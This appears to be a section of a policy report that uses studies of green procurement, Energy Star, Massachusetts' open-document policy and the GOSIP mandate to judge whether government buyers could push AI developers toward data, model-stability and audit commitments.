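None of the AI cases has a comparison group, so it is hard to say what the suppliers would have done if governments had asked for nothing. Economists who study green procurement have better data, because some cities and agencies set environmental conditions while similar ones did not. In three older cases from the computing industry, American governments used purchasing to promote an energy label, a document format and a set of network protocols.

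### Green buildings in California

Simcoe and Toffel (2014), in *Government Green Procurement Spillovers*, studied whether cities that required green standards for their own buildings also changed what private developers built. Most of the cities chose LEED, a certificate from the non-profit US Green Building Council. LEED awards points for features ranging from bike racks to the clean-up of polluted land. The main comparison excluded seven cities whose rules bound private developers, so the policies it covered placed no duty on them.

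Cities with such policies tend to be larger, richer and greener than others, so their developers might have built more green buildings anyway. Simcoe and Toffel therefore matched them with cities that had no policy but had a similar population and share of Toyota Priuses, a rough measure of residents' environmental tastes. This left 26 cities with a policy and 180 without one. The two groups were also similar in income, education and number of solar installations.

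Each year that a policy had been in force was associated with 2.1 more private buildings registered for LEED, the first step towards certification. That is about 30% of the average total of 7.4 private registrations per city between 2001 and 2008. City governments registered about 0.56 more buildings a year, so the private increase was almost four times as large.

Local suppliers responded too. About nine more architects, contractors and other professionals passed the LEED exam each year in cities with a policy, an increase of 22%, although this estimate is less certain. The effects also reached 80 cities that had no policy but bordered a city that did. Private registrations there rose by 12% and the number of accredited professionals by 10%, compared with 291 matched cities.

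The evidence is weaker when Simcoe and Toffel follow the same cities before and after they adopted a policy. Private registrations still rose faster in adopting cities, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect. The evidence of an effect on neighbouring cities was stronger, but professionals there had already begun to seek accreditation at a faster rate before the policies started, perhaps because public debate had alerted them. Matching also can't remove unmeasured differences between cities.

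The most useful finding for other markets is how the policies probably worked. Simcoe and Toffel favour the explanation that developers were waiting for architects who knew the LEED standard, while architects were waiting for clients who wanted it. A city that promised to build to LEED gave architects a reason to learn it, and private developers could then hire them. If the policies had mainly made people aware of LEED, the effect should have been larger in greener cities, and if they had mainly lowered existing suppliers' prices, it should have been larger in small markets. Neither was the case.

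Conditions in construction were unusually favourable. Governments account for 26% of American spending on maintenance and repair construction, and LEED was just emerging as the leading standard. Building owners also profited from certification. Studies that Simcoe and Toffel cite found that certified buildings rent for 3% to 5% more, while the extra design and paperwork cost about $30,000 for a typical project. Simcoe and Toffel warn against applying their own results to markets where the government buys little or buyers gain little from the standard.

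A similar premium would not quite cover the cost of a company-wide promise about data. The hypothetical supplier in the earlier example had $950 million of private sales in the case where its public share was smaller. A premium of 3% to 5% on those sales would bring in about $29 million to $48 million a year, less than the $57 million of data income it would give up.

### Green contracts and new products in Germany

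In *Does green public procurement trigger environmental innovations?*, Krieger and Zipperer (2022) studied the companies that win green contracts. They matched a survey of 6,373 German firms with European records of public contracts. They counted a contract as green if the buyer had scored bids on an environmental criterion, such as emissions or energy use. The European Court of Justice allowed award criteria of this kind in the Helsinki bus case.

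Krieger and Zipperer found that firms that had won a green contract within the past three years were 20 percentage points more likely to introduce a more environmentally friendly product. Firms that win green contracts may have been greener to begin with, so they also controlled for whether a firm ever won one between 2006 and 2015. The whole effect came from small and medium-sized firms, whose probability rose by 25 points, with no significant effect on larger firms. They suggest that smaller firms depend more on each contract.

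Green contracts also had no significant effect on how firms made their products, perhaps because buyers' criteria covered products more than processes. Both results are discouraging for governments that want large AI developers to change how they handle data, since data handling is closer to a production process than a product feature. But only 94 firms in the sample had ever won a green contract, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect among large firms.

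A green product made for a public buyer can find other customers. Krieger and Zipperer describe a 2010 Norwegian competition for a car ferry, in which price counted for 60% of the score and most of the rest depended on energy use and emissions. The ferry also had to be at least 15% to 20% more energy-efficient than the existing diesel one. The shipbuilder Fjellstrand produced the world's first large all-electric ferry and had received 53 more orders for the type by 2018. But the ferry is a famous success, and green procurement probably has a much smaller effect on average. Orsatti and colleagues, whom Krieger and Zipperer cite, found that a 1% rise in green procurement in an American region was associated with about 0.05% more green patents.

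### When private buyers switch the other way

Government purchases of a greener product can also reduce private demand for it. Marron (1997), in *Buying Green*, argues that the effect depends on how costs change as production grows. If each extra unit costs more to make, government orders raise the price and some private buyers return to the ordinary product. If larger volumes make production cheaper, the price falls and more private buyers choose the greener product.

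Suppose a government raises its yearly purchases of recycled paper from 20 tonnes to 50, and private buyers buy two tonnes less for every 1% increase in price. The table uses invented numbers to show three possible results.

| | Price | Government | Private buyers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the policy | – | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Mills cannot expand | +15% | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Mills expand at rising cost | +10% | 50 | 60 | 110 |
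| Larger volumes cut costs | −5% | 50 | 90 | 140 |

If recycled-paper mills cannot expand, government purchases do not increase the country's total use of recycled paper. Private buyers who gave it up switch to the ordinary paper that the government no longer buys. Marron adds that a green purchasing policy can even increase environmental damage, because it may raise total paper production.

The California results look more like the last row, because private construction moved in the same direction as public construction. Simcoe and Toffel found no clear example of a full offset in green procurement, though they note that the supply of green electricity responds slowly to demand.

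The argument applies unevenly to AI. A developer that promises one agency not to train on its data can make the same promise to a bank, because the supply of such promises is not limited. But the developer may value the bank's data more once it has lost the agency's, and try harder to keep the right to use it. Audits, like recycled paper, are limited in supply in the short run. If agencies hire most of the qualified AI auditors, private customers will have to wait or pay more until more auditors are trained.

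### Energy Star computers

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched its Energy Star label for computers in June 1992. *Energy Star Computers* describes a voluntary bargain in which manufacturers agreed to make their equipment more efficient and EPA let them use its logo. To qualify, a machine had to switch to a low-power "sleep" mode when idle.

President Clinton added federal demand for Energy Star computers on 21 April 1993. *Executive Order 12845* (Federal Register, 1993) justified this by calling the government "the largest purchaser of computer equipment in the world". From 18 October that year, any microcomputers, monitors and associated printers that agencies bought had to meet the Energy Star requirements, according to *Specifying energy efficiency to stimulate the market*.

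The label then spread quickly. E Magazine's *The Coming of Green Computers* reported about a year after the order that nearly 300 manufacturers of computers, printers and related products had joined the program. By July 1994 all the major manufacturers offered labeled products, more than 2,000 in total, according to EPA's *Purchasing An Energy Star Computer*. The timing supports the common view that the order spread the label. Research cited by Simcoe and Toffel also suggests that the government's preference encouraged innovation in efficient electronics.

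But the industry was already moving toward more efficient computers. *Asleep on the job*, written before the first logos appeared in June 1993, lists Apple, IBM, Hewlett-Packard and Digital Equipment among 18 firms that had agreed to improve their desktop machines. Laptop makers had reason to develop power-saving features anyway, to make batteries last longer. Manufacturers could also advertise the logo to customers who wanted lower electricity bills. Nobody can observe the market without the order, so it is unclear how many of the 2,000 products resulted from it. The order probably did more to bring in the remaining manufacturers than to persuade the largest ones.

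The change reached private buyers partly because a company that had built sleep mode into a computer for federal offices would have gained little by making another model without it.

### Massachusetts and open documents

A government that stores its records in one company's file format may need that company's software to read them decades later. In September 2005 Massachusetts decided that its executive branch would use only non-proprietary document formats from 1 January 2007, according to eWeek's *Massachusetts Verdict* (2005). The state accepted PDF and the OpenDocument Format (ODF), which any software company could use, but not Microsoft Office's formats. The policy applied to about 80,000 users, according to the Corporate Counsel Business Journal.

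Microsoft called Massachusetts's policy "costly and unnecessary". It could have met the state's demand by adding ODF to Office, but Redmond Channel Partner's *Open Warfare* (2006) reported that the company chose to submit its own format, Open XML, to Ecma International, a standards body, and then to the International Organization for Standardization. Massachusetts accepted Open XML in 2007. Microsoft's *Open XML* presented this decision, and a similar one in Denmark, as a victory for choice.

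Massachusetts may have influenced Microsoft, which offered its format for standardisation only months after the state had excluded it. Standardisation affected all of Microsoft's customers, because any software company could then use the published specification. But other governments were also considering open formats. Legislators in five states tried and failed to pass laws on them in 2007, and together these efforts may have worried Microsoft more than one state's orders did. Microsoft added built-in ODF support to Office in 2009, two years after Massachusetts had stopped insisting on it, so the state deserves little credit for that change.

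Massachusetts also changed its policy under pressure. Andrew Updegrove, a lawyer who followed the dispute closely, wrote that Microsoft had lobbied the state's technology division relentlessly. eWeek's *Mass. Embraces MS Open XML Document Format* quotes his objection that only Office used Open XML, while ODF had about 30 adopters. The state had weakened its own position through poor preparation. The Office of the State Auditor found the state's research on open standards sufficient, but found flaws in how it issued the policy and analysed the costs.

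Shah and Kesan (2009), in *Running code as part of an open standards policy*, concluded that the promised economic and technical benefits of such policies never emerged. They blamed a lack of "running code", meaning several independent programs that follow the standard and work together. Thirty programs may nominally support a format and still fail to open one another's files correctly.

### GOSIP and the internet's protocols

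In the late 1980s the US government chose Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a family of international protocols, as its standard for exchanging data between computers. It called its selection of these protocols GOSIP, and from August 1990 agencies had to specify them when buying new networking equipment. The *GOSIP Overview*, a 1991 guide, described the government as the largest single buyer of such equipment and forecast $22.5 billion in procurement spending in fiscal 1992. It also announced "the retirement" of TCP/IP, the protocols the internet now uses.

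The government dropped the requirement less than five years after it took effect. *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publications (FIPS) 146-2* (1995), from NIST, the federal standards agency, let agencies choose among open standards, including internet standards.

Suppliers had responded to the mandate to some extent. According to the *GOSIP Overview*, they were putting less emphasis on their proprietary products and developing ones based on OSI. But it also said that there was "only a smattering" of certified products and that these were immature. IEEE Spectrum's *OSI* blames slow committees in which rival companies argued over every detail. It also points to cost, since engineers could load TCP/IP for free, while companies that wanted to use OSI had to buy paper copies of the standards.

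The mandate had a large gap, since it told agencies what to buy but not what to use. Purvy (2022), in *GOSIP & compliance*, a post to an internet history mailing list, quotes an account that network administrators kept running TCP/IP for this reason. In 1994, Tech Monitor cited observers who said that most of the OSI technology bought under the mandate was "simply left in its wrapping". Other buyers got exemptions. Cole (2022), in *GOSIP & compliance*, recalls that teams wanted whatever got their job done faster and more cheaply.

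These recollections are decades old, but Bradner (1994) noted at the time, in *Not Just GOSIP Anymore*, that use of TCP/IP had kept growing. Bradner helped run the organisation that set the internet's standards and so was hardly neutral, but the government's later retreat supports the account.

Stricter enforcement might not have saved OSI, because a network becomes more valuable as more people join it. An agency that used only OSI would have found it harder to exchange data with universities and companies that used TCP/IP. Private buyers therefore had good reason to choose the protocol other buyers were using instead of the one the government required.

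A public buyer did, however, help TCP/IP win. In the early 1980s defence agencies paid researchers to build the protocols into popular operating systems. Then, on 1 January 1983, the Defense Department's research agency, ARPA, stopped supporting the old protocol on its network, so its contractors had to adopt TCP/IP to stay connected. ARPA required them to use the new protocols after working software was available for free.

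### What separated success from failure

The four American cases differ in ways that help explain their results.

| Condition | Green building | Energy Star | Massachusetts | GOSIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer's share | Large | Largest single buyer | Small | Largest single buyer |
| Measurable standard | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Tests, but few certified products |
| Costly to make two versions | No | Yes | Probably not | No |
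| Enforcement | Cities controlled their own buildings | Covered all new purchases | State accepted a rival format | Covered purchases, not use |
| Market already moving the same way | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |

Energy Star and GOSIP are the most informative pair to compare. The same government set both requirements within about three years of each other and was the largest customer in both markets, so its size was not enough to make a requirement succeed. Computer makers could add a sleep mode fairly easily and customers benefited at once, whereas customers who adopted OSI had to replace a cheap system that worked with an expensive one that often did not.

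Public procurement also tended to have less effect on private markets when suppliers could cheaply serve public and private buyers differently. The federal OSI mandate did not force anyone to abandon TCP/IP, because agencies could run both and vendors could sell both. Green building is an exception. A developer can easily put up one green building and one ordinary one, but private construction still changed because public and private clients hired the same architects. A public buyer can therefore influence private customers through a shared product or through shared suppliers and skills.

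Four cases are too few to show how much each condition matters. They are also well known because something notable happened in them, and many purchasing rules that changed nothing were probably never written about.

### How large AI developers compare

Large AI developers most clearly fail the condition that public buyers account for a large share of sales. Federal sales are roughly 1% of Anthropic's revenue, while governments account for 26% of spending on building maintenance and repair in the United States. Krieger and Zipperer's results suggest that public buyers have more influence over small suppliers, but small AI companies often depend on a large developer's model and terms. Governments could raise their share by making the same demand together, but their combined order would still have to be very large to matter to developers with tens of billions of dollars in yearly revenue.

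Buyers can easily check some commitments, such as how many days' notice a developer gives before changing a model or whether it gives an auditor access, but they cannot see what it does with stored prompts. A certificate could help, but it may not measure what buyers care about. LEED, for example, rewards a building's design more than its energy use, and the evidence that certified buildings cost less to run is mixed. Similarly, developers might earn an AI certificate for well-written data policies without changing the data they train on.

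The cost of making a separate version for government depends on what the government requires. A developer can cheaply limit a promise about data to its government contract, but a requirement that changes a shared model is more like sleep mode, in that it is more expensive to confine to government buyers.

AI buyers also face GOSIP's enforcement problem, because staff may keep using personal chatbot accounts whatever the agency buys. Blocking unapproved chatbots on the office network would be closer to what ARPA did in 1983, though staff could still use them on their phones.

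The three commitments differ most in whether the market already favors them. OpenAI already promises business customers that it will not train on their data, so public demand could help make that promise standard among smaller developers, as the Energy Star order probably did for energy efficiency among computer makers. Public demand is less likely to end training on data from free consumer accounts, because that data is part of what the supplier gets in return for the service. The market works against stable policies because developers compete by replacing their models. A government that insisted on keeping an old model for years might find that its own staff preferred the newer product, as buyers of OSI equipment did.

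Audit access has the best chance of spreading through shared suppliers, as LEED did. Few customers ask for independent audits, so developers have little reason to prepare for them. Specialists also have little reason to train as AI auditors, since few developers let them in. California's planned register of auditors does not guarantee them any work. If several governments required audits to the same published standard, auditors would have paying clients, and a hospital or bank could later hire the same people, provided the developer agreed to give them access.
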